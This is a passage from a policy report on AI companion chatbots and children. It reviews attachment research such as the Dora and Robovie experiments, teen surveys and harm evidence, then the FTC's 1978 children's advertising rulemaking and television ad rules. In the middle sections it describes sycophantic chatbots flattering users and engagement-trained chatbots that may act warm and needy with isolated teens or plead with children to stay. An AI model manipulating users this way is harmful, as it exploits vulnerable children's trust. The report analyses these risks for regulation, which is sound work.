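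With older children, researchers can measure the bond by asking about it. Calvert, Putnam and colleagues (2020), in *Young Children's Mathematical Learning From Intelligent Characters*, studied 217 children averaging nearly five years old, almost all from college-educated families. The children played a game in which Dora the Explorer, a television character, buys supplies for a birthday party. Balloons come down a conveyor belt, and Dora asks questions such as what three and one make. A researcher hidden behind a screen chose Dora's replies from a menu, so Dora seemed to understand the children, and one exclaimed, "She's talking to me!"

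Before the game, the children rated Dora on a five-point scale for being trustworthy, cute, a friend and someone who made them feel safe. In the first study, which had 50 children, those more attached to Dora answered correctly sooner, by almost six seconds for each extra point. This is only a correlation, and the second study gives a reason to doubt that attachment made the children faster. Calvert and colleagues randomly assigned 94 children to play with either Dora or the voice of an unseen woman, and the two groups answered equally fast. When the groups were pooled, children who felt closer to Dora were still somewhat faster (by 2.6 seconds per point, just short of statistical significance), although more than half of the pooled children had played without her. Children who like Dora may have watched more educational television or be more at ease with such games.

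Children who had played with Dora did do better when they afterwards had to solve four similar problems with real stickers and crayons, getting about half a problem more right. In the third study, with 73 children, Dora either responded to what a child said or carried on regardless, as she does on television. The responsive version raised the score by about two thirds of a problem, apparently because it got children to say more numbers aloud. It also corrected mistakes and let children try again, so the benefit may come from practice as much as from conversation.

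These experiments support the idea that attachment can help young children learn, though the gains are small and the samples modest. They also suggest how a bond could be misused. One question on the attachment scale is whether the child believes what Dora tells her. A study that Calvert and colleagues cite found that children aged three to six who trusted a television character more also learned more science from it. A child who trusts a character is presumably more open to whatever it teaches, including reasons to keep playing as well as arithmetic.

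### Robovie in the closet

In the best-known experiment on older children's feelings about a machine, each child developed those feelings within 15 minutes. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Robovie, You’ll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, introduced 90 children (30 each aged 9, 12 and 15) to Robovie, a humanoid robot on wheels that a hidden operator controlled. Robovie shook hands, explained a coral aquarium, talked about its past in Japan, played a guessing game and asked for a hug, which 94% of the children gave.

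Then a second experimenter interrupted the game and told Robovie that it had to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie objected that this was unfair and hurt its feelings. As the experimenter led it away by the arm, it said that it was scared of the dark and would be all by itself. Afterwards the children answered questions for 50 minutes.

| Share of children who said that | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
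|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Robovie can be their friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| They could trust Robovie with a secret | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |
| A person cannot own Robovie | 13% | 20% | 10% |

The children's judgments of the robot, Robovie, fell between their judgments of a person and of a broom. Nearly all of them (98%) said it would be wrong to put a person in the closet in a similar situation, and all of them said it would be fine to put a broom there. Only 14% called Robovie a living being, while 38% wouldn't commit either way, and one child described it as "half living, half not". Kahn and colleagues also set a stricter test for moral reasoning, in which a child had to judge the treatment wrong, even in a country where it was customary, and justify that judgment by fairness or welfare.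 For Robovie, 31% of the children passed, compared with 74% for a person.

Although 54% of the children said in the interview that putting Robovie in the closet was wrong, only a handful said anything while it was happening. Perhaps they deferred to the adult, or perhaps the long interview encouraged them to form opinions they didn't have at the time. Every child heard Robovie claim to have feelings, so the experiment can't show how much its pleas affected their responses. And because a human was choosing Robovie's words, it behaved better than any autonomous robot could have in 2012. When asked, 81% of the children rejected the suggestion that someone at a computer was controlling it. Chatbots can now hold such a conversation without a hidden operator, which makes the experiment more relevant than it was.

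Kahn and colleagues found no significant differences between 9- and 12-year-olds and a clear decline by 15, but most of the 15-year-olds still thought the robot could be their friend. A rule that protected only children under 13 would leave out many older children who form the same kind of bond, though less often.

The evidence that children form bonds with artificial characters is strong. It covers toddlers, preschoolers and teenagers, and includes behaviour such as nurturing and hugging as well as children's answers to questions. The evidence on how long the bonds last is weaker, because the robot and Dora experiments each involved a single session.

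### What surveys of teenagers measure

Surveys show that many young people have the opportunity to form such bonds with chatbots. In April and May 2025, NORC at the University of Chicago surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that considers AI companions an unacceptable risk for young users. Robb and Mann's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), which reports the results, made the news for its finding that 72% had used an AI companion.

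The question defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), this included general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude as well as Character.AI and Replika. Robb told Education Week (2025) that the figure was so high that some teenagers may have confused companions with the language models behind them, despite the definition, but he thought many were probably using companions even if the number was inflated. Sources also differ on regular use. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reports that half of teenagers use companions regularly, while Axios reported that more than half of those who had tried one do. If Axios is right, regular users could be fewer than 40% of all teenagers.

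None of these figures measures attachment. A teenager who joked around with a character once counts as a user, and so does one who confides in the same character every night. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, distinguishes uses for managing feelings, for fun and for finding oneself. These uses could carry quite different risks, but counting minutes or messages would not tell them apart.

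*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) drew on teenagers' own accounts of trouble with companion chatbots. These accounts are good evidence that some teenagers feel they rely on a companion too much, but they can't show how common this is, because people who post about a problem aren't a representative sample of users.

Better surveys are coming, but they won't establish cause and effect. Common Sense Media (2026) has started a series on AI use by tweens and teens that will survey a new group each year. This will show whether attachment becomes more common, but because the series doesn't follow the same children, it won't show whether a lonely 13-year-old becomes lonelier at 14 after a year with an AI companion.

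### Whether a bond keeps a child using the product

There is little direct evidence that a child will spend more time with a character she loves, though it seems obvious. In BOLD's *Children's favorite media characters as teachers*, an account of the first Dora study, Calvert reported that children who felt closer to Dora were more likely to make small talk with her. Those children may just have been more talkative. The small talk did not measurably help children learn, since it had no significant effect on speed or on the sticker problems in any of the three studies. A developer who measured learning by the number of replies would have counted chat about favourite colours as much as answers to sums.

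Research with robots gives some experimental support to the idea that warmth holds a child's attention. *A Long-Term Study of Young Children's Rapport, Social Emulation, and Language Learning* describes an earlier experiment in which a storytelling robot with a more expressive voice increased children's engagement and taught them more words. However, an expressive voice also makes a story easier to follow. Among the children who met the robot Robovie, 84% thought they might like to spend time with it if they were lonely, but this is a prediction rather than a record of use.

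A trial with adults gives a reason to doubt that bonds are the main cause of habitual use. It assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the field. De Freitas and colleagues' experiment on farewells supports the same doubt, because curiosity and sometimes anger kept adults in the conversation after they had said goodbye.

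The claim that children use a product more when they bond with it is plausible but only weakly supported. Other things also increase use, so the kind of rule matters. A feature rule against simulated emotion would not cover a word game that children struggle to stop playing, but an objective rule against maximizing return visits would cover both the game and an AI companion.

### Whether the bond does harm

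Families have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of teenagers, and many studies find that heavy users of companion chatbots are lonelier or in worse mental health than others. Sceptics reply that people may turn to chatbots because they are already unhappy, and simple arithmetic shows how much of the pattern this alone could explain.

Suppose that 20 of 100 teenagers are lonely, and that 60% of the lonely ones and 20% of the others use AI companions. Suppose also that the companions have no effect on anyone's loneliness. Then 12 of the 28 users are lonely, or 43%, compared with 8 of the 72 non-users, or 11%. Users are almost four times as likely as non-users to be lonely, but only because lonely teenagers were more likely to become users.

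Researchers can reduce this problem by questioning the same people twice and estimating two equations:

loneliness later = a × loneliness now + b × chatbot use now

chatbot use later = c × chatbot use now + d × loneliness now

If chatbots make people lonely, b should be positive, and if loneliness drives people to chatbots, d should be positive. Both can be true, and *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found links in both directions. *AI Technology Panic*, a study of adolescents that used this method, found that mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later mental health problems. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of problematic AI use, notes that the study also examined whether motives such as escape and social contact explained the connection. The study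 is the best evidence for the sceptics because it concerns minors, but it covers dependence on AI in general, not attachment to a companion. The method also can't rule out a third cause, such as a change of school that makes a child both lonelier and more reliant on a chatbot.

Studies on both sides rely on weak measures. Many questionnaires on AI dependence are adapted from scales for social media or smartphone addiction. The scoping review on mental health harms warns that questions about craving and withdrawal can mix up emotional dependence with practical dependence. A teenager who reports that she would struggle without her chatbot may rely on it for company or for help with her algebra homework. Nearly all the outcomes are self-reported, so a user's mood on the day can affect her answers about both the chatbot and her friends.

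*Living with AI Companions* (2026), the longest follow-up of companion users, found signs of harm. It surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being "through lower human interaction". Many parents worry about this mechanism, but the study was not designed to examine children, and almost two thirds of the original participants didn't return. The study used a statistical correction for the dropouts, which depends on assumptions about why people leave.

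The main analysis also included 108 returning participants who had stopped using chatbots, and counted their use as zero. They may have quit because their lives had improved, for instance because they had made friends, which would produce the same association. The researchers got consistent results when they repeated the analysis with only the 331 people who still used chatbots, so the quitters alone are less likely to explain the finding. But people who kept using chatbots may still have chatted less as their friendships grew.

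Only a trial with random assignment can address this directly, and the available ones involve adults. In 2025 Fang and colleagues published a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* reports that heavy or emotionally expressive use in the trial went with more loneliness and emotional reliance for some people, while others got short-term relief. Fang and colleagues randomized whether people typed or spoke and what they were asked to talk about, but participants decided how long to chat. The finding about heavy use is therefore a correlation like the others, though journalists and legislators could easily mistake it for experimental proof that heavy use makes people lonely.

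The 21-day trial that compared a companion with word games did randomize whether people had a companion at all. It found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. People who wanted to connect with others tended to see the chatbot as more human, which was in turn correlated with reporting larger effects on their dealings with real people. The overall finding is good evidence against a large effect on the average adult over three weeks. But with about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only average differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more. If a companion seriously harmed 2% of users, only about two people in the trial would have been harmed.

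Flattery could harm even users who aren't lonely. In experiments that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026, adults who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, this is stronger evidence than the surveys, although they measured people's intentions and not what they later did. Children might be affected more, since they are still learning how to make up after a quarrel, or less, since parents and teachers often step in, but a study of adults can't show which.

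Lonely children may also benefit. Some students who used chatbots built on GPT-3, an older language model, felt supported and less lonely, and *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* suggests that companions may be a lifeline for students in acute distress. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* reports that a large study of Japanese adults found the strongest positive link between companion use and well-being among those who were very lonely. It also points to lower well-being among people who use companions intensively, disclose a lot and have little human support. The people with the most to gain from a companion may therefore be the ones most at risk.

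The evidence that attachment to chatbots harms children is weak. But the studies don't show that the bonds are safe either, because they are too short, too small or too dependent on volunteers to detect a rare but serious harm. The possible benefits are a stronger argument against banning companions than against restricting what they are trained to maximize. Such a restriction would let a lonely teenager keep her companion and only stop the company from tuning it to keep her talking. The company might reply that it can't make the companion good enough to help her without feedback on what keeps users talking, although Meta's reliance on annotators suggests otherwise.

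### Whether training for engagement strengthens the bond

The evidence is thinnest for the claim that matters most to a rule on training objectives, which is that training a chatbot to maximize a score can make it encourage attachment. The claim is inferred from two findings. Training tends to increase whatever raises the score, as the experience of Chai, Meta and OpenAI shows, and some of the things that raise scores also encourage attachment. Flattery made Cheng's participants want to come back. *I am here for you* (2025) found that chatbots with a relational style appeal to adolescents, especially those who are socially and emotionally vulnerable. If a company selects the version that teenagers prefer, it is likely to get a more relational one, whether or not anyone intended to encourage attachment.

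Williams and colleagues' simulations make the finding about vulnerable adolescents more worrying. A model that singled out users the way theirs did could learn to act warm and needy with teenagers who seem isolated, and matter-of-fact with the rest, though this is still conjecture for children's products.

Training for engagement may also be only loosely linked to attachment. A chatbot rewarded for message counts may learn to use cliffhangers, which can lengthen a conversation without making anyone fonder of the chatbot. Training on heart reactions made Meta's assistant too quick to say goodbye, which is unlikely to build a close relationship. A developer can also produce strong attachment without an engagement target. Robovie's script did so in 15 minutes, although it was written to study children's reasoning.

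A rule on training objectives would therefore prevent only some of the attachment that worries legislators, and some of what it prevented would be compulsive use with little attachment. A legislature could defend such a rule better by citing the pressure on children's time and choices than by promising fewer emotional bonds. The farewell experiment offers at least some evidence of that pressure, though from adults.

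Companies could test the claim about training more directly than academics can. A company that already trains its chatbot for engagement could give a random half of its teenage users, with their parents' consent, a version trained without that objective. It could then follow both groups' attachment, sleep and time with friends for several months, and see whether the teenagers given the new version become less dependent on the chatbot or merely less interested in it. It would be hard to justify giving an engagement-trained chatbot to children who don't already use one, because the experimenters would suspect that it harms them.

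## The Federal Trade Commission's failed attempt to restrict television advertising to children

In the late 1970s, American regulators had better evidence that television advertising took advantage of young children than legislators now have about chatbots. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, spent three years trying to write a rule based on this evidence. It gave up in 1981, although its staff still considered the problem real.

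### The proposal of 1978

The idea came from advocacy groups. The Cato Institute's *The FTC and Children's Advertising* reported at the time that Action for Children's Television had petitioned for a ban on televised candy advertising aimed at children, and that the Center for Science in the Public Interest had petitioned for a ban on advertising high-sugar snacks to them. Michael Pertschuk, who became FTC chairman in 1977, made children's advertising his first initiative. In *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to Advertising Deregulation* (Pertschuk, 1982), he recalled questioning whether advertising sugared candy and cereal to children as young as three was commercial exploitation.

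Tracy Westen, then a deputy director at the agency, ran the proceeding. He writes in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (2006) that the FTC knew in 1977 that children aged 2 to 11 watched about 25 hours of television a week and saw at least 20,000 commercials a year, 7,000 of them for sugared products. The staff's February 1978 report went further than the petitions by proposing to ban all advertising to the youngest children. The commissioners voted unanimously on February 28 to begin a rulemaking, according to *Fairness and Unfairness in Television Product Advertising*, a 1978 law review note. On April 27 they published a three-part proposal.

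| Children in the audience | Products | Proposed rule | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too young to understand selling (at first, under 8) | All | Ban on advertising | They don't know that anyone is trying to sell them something |
| Aged 8 to 11 | Foods most likely to cause tooth decay | Ban on advertising | They recognize an advertisement but can't weigh a sweet now against bad teeth later |
| Aged 8 to 11 | Other sugared foods | Health or nutrition messages, paid for by advertisers | They can make some use of information |

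The proposal covered advertising directed to these children or seen by audiences with a "significant proportion" of them, so its reach depended on what proportion counted as significant. The FTC also asked for comments on milder measures, such as limiting particular selling techniques. Westen writes that these received much less attention.

### Unfairness or deception

The FTC can act only against practices that are deceptive or unfair. An advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects the consumer's choice, and the FTC judges advertisements for children from a child's point of view. *Advertising to Kids and the FTC* (Beales, 2004) lists several cases the agency won or settled on this ground. One commercial showed a ballerina doll pirouetting on one toe unassisted, which the doll couldn't actually do. Adults might have suspected a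 trick, but a child would have expected the doll to pirouette as shown.

Westen's team argued that even a truthful cereal commercial deceived the youngest children by omission, since they didn't know they were watching an advertisement. The staff compared such commercials to subliminal advertising, which people then believed could influence viewers without their noticing. The argument was weaker for a ten-year-old who knew what a commercial was. In that case, the main complaint was that the product would rot her teeth.

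Unfairness could cover that harm even if nobody had been misled. The D.C. Circuit's *Association of National Advertisers, Inc., et al. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1980) lists the three factors that the FTC then considered: whether a practice offended public policy, was immoral, and substantially injured consumers. The agency had written this test for a 1964 rule on cigarette warnings, and the Supreme Court endorsed it in 1972, as MacLeod, Brunins and Kertesz recount in *Three Rules and a Constitution*. The test gave the agency a lot of freedom, but few earlier decisions showed the limits of that freedom.

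The published proposal invoked both deception and unfairness. Westen remembers deception as a key legal basis, but Mnookin and Foote (1980), in *The "kid vid" crusade*, say the FTC relied mainly on unfairness and passed over a better established standard because it was more confining. Pertschuk's speeches support their reading, since he set out a theory of unfairness and spoke of a "conviction" that advertising to children was inherently unfair. An agency that relies on a test of morality invites accusations that it is enforcing its own tastes, and opponents made them within days.

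The FTC narrowed its test for unfairness in 1980, and Congress later wrote the new version into law. A practice is now unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The FTC would have to meet this test to treat training children's chatbots to maximize engagement as unfair. The first element would be difficult to prove because existing studies show little about harm to children.

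### When children learn that an advertisement is selling something

To understand an advertisement, a child has to tell it from the program, realize that somebody made it to sell her something, and trust it less for that reason. These abilities develop at different ages. Psychologists told the FTC that some children of three to five thought the characters were real and lived inside the television set. Slightly older children said they could tell a commercial from a program, but when asked what the difference was, they might answer that commercials were funnier. According to Westen, children grasp the commercial motive between the ages of six and eight.

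One psychologist tried to describe how a very young child would understand a Frosted Flakes commercial with a cartoon tiger. In his or her account, the child believes that the tiger is her friend, loves her, and wants her to eat the cereal so that she will grow up big and strong like him. A child who understands the commercial this way takes it as advice from a kind adult.

After more than 60,000 pages of written comments and 6,000 pages of hearing transcripts, the staff concluded that children aged six and under trusted television advertising indiscriminately and didn't understand its persuasive bias. This was a slightly narrower group than the under-eights in the original proposal. By then the staff expected the rulemaking to fail, and Westen says they wrote the report partly as a message to future advocates, which gave them a reason to state the finding firmly. But they were just as frank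 about the weaknesses of the remedies they proposed. The Supreme Court of Canada later relied on the finding when it upheld Quebec's ban on advertising to children.

The FTC staff saw no point in adding a disclosure to commercials for the youngest children, because a child who doesn't understand persuasion can't use a warning about it. A notice telling a five-year-old that her chatbot was trained to keep her talking would fail for the same reason. Older children could learn to spot a television commercial because it was separate from the program, but they might do worse with chatbots. If a company has trained a chatbot to prolong conversations, any reply can contain persuasion, with nothing to separate it from the rest of the story.

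### The nanny, the lawsuit and Congress

A *Washington Post* editorial attacked the proposal on March 1, 1978, the day after the vote. It agreed that children should eat less sugar but called the plan "a preposterous intervention" that would make the agency a "great national nanny". It argued that the FTC wanted to protect children from their parents' weakness and parents from their children's wailing, and that this was a job for a governess, not the government.

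In his lecture *Stoning the National Nanny*, Pertschuk said he had expected most members of Congress to hesitate before siding with sellers of junk food against children, and had presented the rule as a defence of the family. In his view, the editorial hurt him politically by casting the FTC as the threat to parents' authority. It also came from a newspaper that usually supported the agency, and it used ridicule, which signalled to Congress that attacking the proposal would carry little risk. By May 1, Senators Weicker and Hollings had both told Pertschuk what they thought of the proposal, according to *Cable TV in 1978* (1978), an issue of a broadcasting magazine.

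The industries raised $16 million to fight the rule, about a quarter of the FTC's budget. Their lobbying coordinator told Pertschuk he was about to meet representatives of 32 companies and associations. The opponents included broadcasters, toy makers, the cereal, sugar and candy industries, and farmers who grew wheat for sugared cereals. Cigarette companies didn't advertise to children, but they joined because they expected to be next.

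Four trade associations also tried to remove Pertschuk from the proceeding, mainly because of a November 1977 speech in which he said that advertisers exploited children's credulousness. When he refused to step aside, they sued, and Kellogg joined them. Judge Gesell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia disqualified him in *Association of Nat. Advertisers v. F. T. C* (1978). Gesell reasoned that FTC rulemaking had some features of a trial, such as cross-examination, and that Pertschuk had prejudged the facts, which a judge may not do.

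The D.C. Circuit reversed the decision. It held that a trial concerns what a particular party did, whereas rulemaking deals with general facts, such as whether young children understand commercials, and that officials can't make policy without discussing those facts in public. To disqualify an official, challengers therefore had to show clearly and convincingly that the official had "an unalterably closed mind". Pertschuk had won, but he withdrew anyway so that the proceeding would look fair, which left four commissioners to vote on the rule.

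Congress did more damage to the FTC. It let the agency's funding lapse in the spring of 1980, which briefly shut it down. The FTC Improvements Act of that year then barred the agency from using unfairness as the basis for a rule in the children's advertising proceeding or any substantially similar one. The Act also allowed Congress to veto the agency's rules, a power that the courts later struck down. After the rulemaking ended, Congress was unwilling to reauthorize the agency for more than a decade.

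The prohibition didn't cover deception, so the FTC could still have tried to write a rule for the youngest children on that ground. In the final report, the FTC staff explained why they thought it couldn't be done.

### Finding young children in a mixed audience

Television sent the same commercial to everyone watching, so the FTC could protect young children only by restricting what their fellow viewers saw. The obvious approach was to pick out programs with a large share of young viewers. The staff defined young children as those aged two to six, using standard industry data, and tested several thresholds. Beales, who had written one of the audience studies as a young FTC economist, summarizes the results for the national networks:

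| Young children's share of the audience | Network programs covered |
|---|---|
| At least 50% | One, *Captain Kangaroo* |
| At least 30% | The same one |
| At least 20% | 24, most of them on weekend mornings |

The 20% threshold would have been less useful than it looks, because young children did only 13% of their viewing on weekend mornings. If their exposure to advertising followed their viewing, a complete ban on weekend-morning advertising would have left 87% of that exposure in place. Up to 80% of the people watching the restricted programs would also have been older than six, so the reason for the ban wouldn't have applied to them.

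A hypothetical example shows why no threshold solves this problem. Suppose a cartoon has one million viewers, 200,000 of them aged two to six, and an evening comedy has 20 million, one million of them in that age group. Young children make up 20% of the cartoon's audience and 5% of the comedy's. A 20% threshold would cover the cartoon but miss the comedy, which reaches five times as many young children. A 5% threshold would cover both, but it would also block advertising to the comedy's 19 million older viewers.

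The staff looked for definitions that didn't depend on shares. They considered banning advertisements "aimed at" young children, but couldn't decide whether this should depend on the advertiser's intent or on who saw the advertisement. They couldn't rely on the content of advertisements and programs either, because the same material appealed to older and younger children. Popularity was also a problem. The program that most young children watched was *I Love Lucy*, a comedy made for adults, and Westen feared a rule that banned advertising there and allowed it during Saturday cartoons.

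A ban also threatened the funding of children's programs, which advertising paid for. If the ban was based on audience share, it would have cost the most to the programs that were best at attracting young children, and the networks asked why they would keep making them. The FTC's hearing officer wanted figures, and a letter from Michigan State University (1979) gave estimates of what the networks would lose if the FTC banned certain kinds of advertising in programs whose audiences were at least 50%, 30% or 20% children. Those estimates counted everyone aged 2 to 11 as children, a much larger group than the one the staff finally wanted to protect.

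The FTC's own figures for 2004 suggest that audiences had changed a lot since 1981, though Beales doubted it. In 2004, children saw about a third of their television ads, and half of their television food ads, during programs whose audiences were at least half children. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of 1981, because they don't single out the youngest children. Still, by 2004 a 50% threshold protecting all children from food advertising would have affected far more than one program.

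A threshold can also be easy to meet because it restricts little. The alcohol industry's voluntary code barred advertising in media where at least half of the audience was under 21. Compliance among alcohol companies rose from half in 1999 to 99% in 2003, but the FTC warned that standards based on percentages alone fail to cover many of the best ways to reach young people, such as programs that are also popular with adults.

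Chatbots avoid part of this problem because settings such as time limits can differ by account. But when a model is trained on all users' behaviour, the data mixes children with adults, as a television audience does. A law that restricted engagement objectives only for products whose users are mostly children would cover a small children's reading app but miss a general assistant with 200 million users, even if 5% of them, or ten million, were children. The reading app's developer would also have a reason to attract more adults, much as the networks would have had a reason to stop making programs for preschoolers.

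The FTC's staff had no reliable way to tell whom an advertiser was aiming at. Intent is less of an obstacle for a rule about training. A chatbot company has to specify what its reward model predicts and which results decide an A/B test, so there is usually a written record of its objective. The record may not show whether the company had children in mind, but regulators wouldn't need to establish that if the rule prohibited using a particular measure as the objective for any model offered to children.

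### Raisins and soda

The part of the proposal about tooth decay failed for a different reason. To ban advertising for the foods most likely to cause decay, the FTC had to identify those foods. Sugar content was a poor proxy because the risk also depends on how often a child eats a food and how long it sticks to her teeth. Dried fruit sticks to teeth while soda washes away quickly, so a ban based on actual risk might have prohibited advertisements for raisins and allowed them for soda. Westen recalls that potato chips were among the worst foods. Dental researchers didn't agree on how to measure the risk, and the staff concluded that no method was accepted widely enough to support a government rule.

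The record also contained little evidence that television advertising made children eat more sugared food, and the staff couldn't link soft-drink commercials to children's long-term ideas about nutrition, which the proposed health messages were meant to correct. Beales adds that the share of children without cavities in their permanent teeth rose from 26% to 55% over the next two decades, while the advertising continued. This shows only that a large improvement didn't require a ban, since better dental care and fluoridated water could easily have outweighed any effect of the commercials.

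A law against maximizing the length of children's conversations with AI would have a version of the raisin problem. Length is easier to measure than the risk of decay, but it too is only a proxy for harm. The law would treat a long conversation about fractions the same as one with a character who pleads with the child to stay. The FTC's experience suggests that a legislature should work through such cases before proposing the rule and decide whether it can defend the awkward ones.

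### Why the rulemaking failed

Beales and other critics blame the failure on overreach. He thinks lobbying alone can't explain why Congress reacted so severely, and that Congress was responding to what people widely saw as a gross intrusion on parents. He contrasts the rulemaking with cases in which the FTC succeeded because parents had no control. In the early 1990s, for example, television commercials with Santa Claus or Popeye urged children to call a telephone number and talk to the character. The call typically cost $2 for the first minute and 45 cents for each additional minute, and the charge appeared on the parents' bill. The FTC challenged these practices as unfair and later banned advertising such numbers to children under 12, except for educational services.

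Those telephone lines are a closer precedent for companion chatbots than cereal commercials, because the companies earned more the longer a child talked to a character. Chatbots only partly pass Beales's test. A parent can refuse to install the app, as a parent could refuse to buy the cereal, but cannot see or change what the company trained the chatbot to maximize.

Overreach explains the ridicule better than it explains Congress's response. The FTC had only asked for comments and never adopted a rule, and Congress was also angry at the agency over many other matters. *The FTC in the 1980's* (Riegel, 1981) describes a backlash from many industries, which persuaded Congress to cut the agency's authority over funerals and product standards as well as advertising to children. Funeral directors objected to a rule that would have made them list their prices, and one congressman defended them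 by appealing to national productivity.

Pertschuk and Westen put more weight on industry's power and on timing. By late 1979, Pertschuk said, almost any bill that its sponsors called regulatory reform would pass the House by two to one. Ronald Reagan then won the presidency, and by March 1981 the rule no longer had the votes. Westen concludes that the FTC ended the proceeding "primarily for political reasons". Both men had led the effort, so they had a motive to blame their opponents, but they also admitted serious mistakes, which makes them more believable. Pertschuk said he had neglected Congress, and Westen thought that combining so many remedies in one proceeding had united every industry that feared any of them.

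The third explanation, that the remedy didn't fit the harm, is the best supported one for the failure of the ban on advertising to the youngest children. The main audience studies date from November 1978, a year and a half before Congress acted and two years before Reagan's election, and a friendlier Congress couldn't have changed who was watching television. Westen, who wanted the rule, and Beales, who argued against reviving it, give nearly the same account of *Captain Kangaroo* and the 20% threshold. MacLeod and colleagues likewise read the closing of the case as a judgment that the ban would have suppressed much legitimate advertising for little benefit.

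Politics explains why the proceeding ended when it did and why the agency suffered for so long afterwards. The charge of overreach is partly the same as the problem of fit, because a ban that can't single out young children also restricts what everyone else sees. It is less clear how the milder measures, which the FTC never seriously pursued, would have fared. One of them was to show young children fewer commercials, and Congress itself limited advertising minutes in children's programs in 1990.

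## The Children's Television Act and the rules around it

The Children's Television Act set the 1990 limit on advertising minutes. A different agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), enforces the Act, and it also licenses television stations and decides whether to renew their licenses. Under the Act and the FCC's rules, stations must keep commercials in children's programs below a set number of minutes, keep a program's characters and toys out of its commercials, and serve children's "educational and informational needs". All three duties still apply in 2026. The first sets a number, the second forbids a specific combination, and the third names a purpose, so the three kinds of rule can be compared.

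### Limits adopted, dropped and restored

The FCC adopted its first policies on children's advertising in 1974. According to *Food Advertising and Marketing Directed at Children and Adolescents in the US*, the policies capped commercials at 12 minutes an hour on weekdays and 9.5 on weekends. They also required a clear separation between programs and commercials, which ruled out host selling, where a program's host or characters advertise to its viewers. In 1984, during the Reagan administration's deregulation of television, the FCC dropped the caps and its restriction on program-length commercials, which are programs that amount to advertisements.

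Before the 1990 Act, CBS had halved *Captain Kangaroo* to 30 minutes in 1981 and moved it to weekends the next year to make room for morning news, according to *Regulations on children's television programming in the United States*. Critics had also accused cartoons such as *My Little Pony* of being mere promotions for toys. *The Regulation of Children's Advertising in the US* (Curran and Richards, 2000) credits the Act largely to Action for Children's Television. The group disbanded once Congress had passed the Act, so one of the most effective watchdogs was gone when stations began deciding what the law required of them.

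### Advertising minutes

The Act capped advertising during children's programs at 12 minutes an hour on weekdays and 10.5 on weekends, one minute more than the 1974 weekend limit. Anyone can check compliance by timing the ads in a recording, and a station applying to renew its license must certify whether it has complied.

The FCC's *Univision Communications Inc., Applications for Renewal of Licenses* (2025) reports that Univision, a Spanish-language broadcaster, admitted that 41 of its stations had run 15 minutes and 45 seconds of commercials in each weekday hour of *Pokémon*. Most of the stations did so 47 times between November 2017 and January 2018. After discovering the mistake, Univision cut the commercials to no more than 12 minutes an hour.

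This was clearly over the limit, yet Univision didn't settle until seven and a half years after the broadcasts. It paid $300,000, which also covered another violation. Entravision, which had stations that aired the same programs, didn't settle until November 30, 2026. The FCC dropped its investigation in exchange for a two-year compliance plan that requires the company to train staff and report new violations within ten business days (Butts, 2026, *Entravision Settles with FCC Over Kidvid Violations*).

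The other violation shows that the count of commercial time depends on how the FCC defines it. After *Pocoyo*, a program for two- to four-year-olds, Univision stations showed a 40-second educational clip that displayed a web address for three seconds. The website had plenty of noncommercial material, but its landing page linked to an app for sale, and FCC staff found a tab labeled "Compra" (buy). Under the FCC's rule on web addresses, all 40 seconds may have counted as commercial time.

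The caps don't restrict what the commercials sell. The FCC therefore avoided the argument over tooth decay that had troubled the Federal Trade Commission, but a station that replaces a commercial for apples with one for candy still complies. California's default limit of one hour per chatbot session has the same weakness, because a company can comply and still train its chatbot to make the child want another session.

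### Toy shows and their toys

In 1991, the FCC brought back its policy on program-length commercials but defined them narrowly as programs that are associated with a product and carry commercials for it. The whole of such a program counts as commercial time.

If a half-hour Saturday cartoon about toy cars contains four minutes of commercials, including 30 seconds for crayons, four minutes count toward the station's limit of ten and a half minutes of commercials per hour. If those 30 seconds advertise the toy cars instead, the entire 30 minutes count as commercial time.

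The FCC's *Cunningham Broadcasting Corporation*, a 2022 notice of proposed fines, attributes this severity to young children's difficulty in telling programs from commercials, which gets worse when a show mixes the two. Characters that children trust are also persuasive in commercials. The notice concerned a commercial for a Hot Wheels garage that aired 11 times during eight episodes of *Team Hot Wheels* in late 2018. Sinclair, the broadcaster that supplied the program, reported that 85 of its own stations had shown the commercial. Other companies said they had aired it inadvertently or that Sinclair had built it into the program, but the FCC accepted neither excuse.

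In 2024 the FCC fined 113 stations a total of $3.3 million, and both Republican appointees dissented (TV Tech, *FCC Orders $3.3M in Fines Against 113 TV Stations*). Sinclair's penalty was $2.6 million, but it settled for $500,000 the next year (Communications Daily, *FCC Settles $2.6 Million Forfeiture Against Sinclair for $500,000*, 2025).

The rule has worked well as a definition because the FCC needs only the program and the commercials to apply it. The FCC doesn't have to show what the station intended or whether any child was misled. In an earlier case, a brief reference to *Yu-Gi-Oh!* trading cards in a commercial during *Yu-Gi-Oh!* was enough for the rule to apply.

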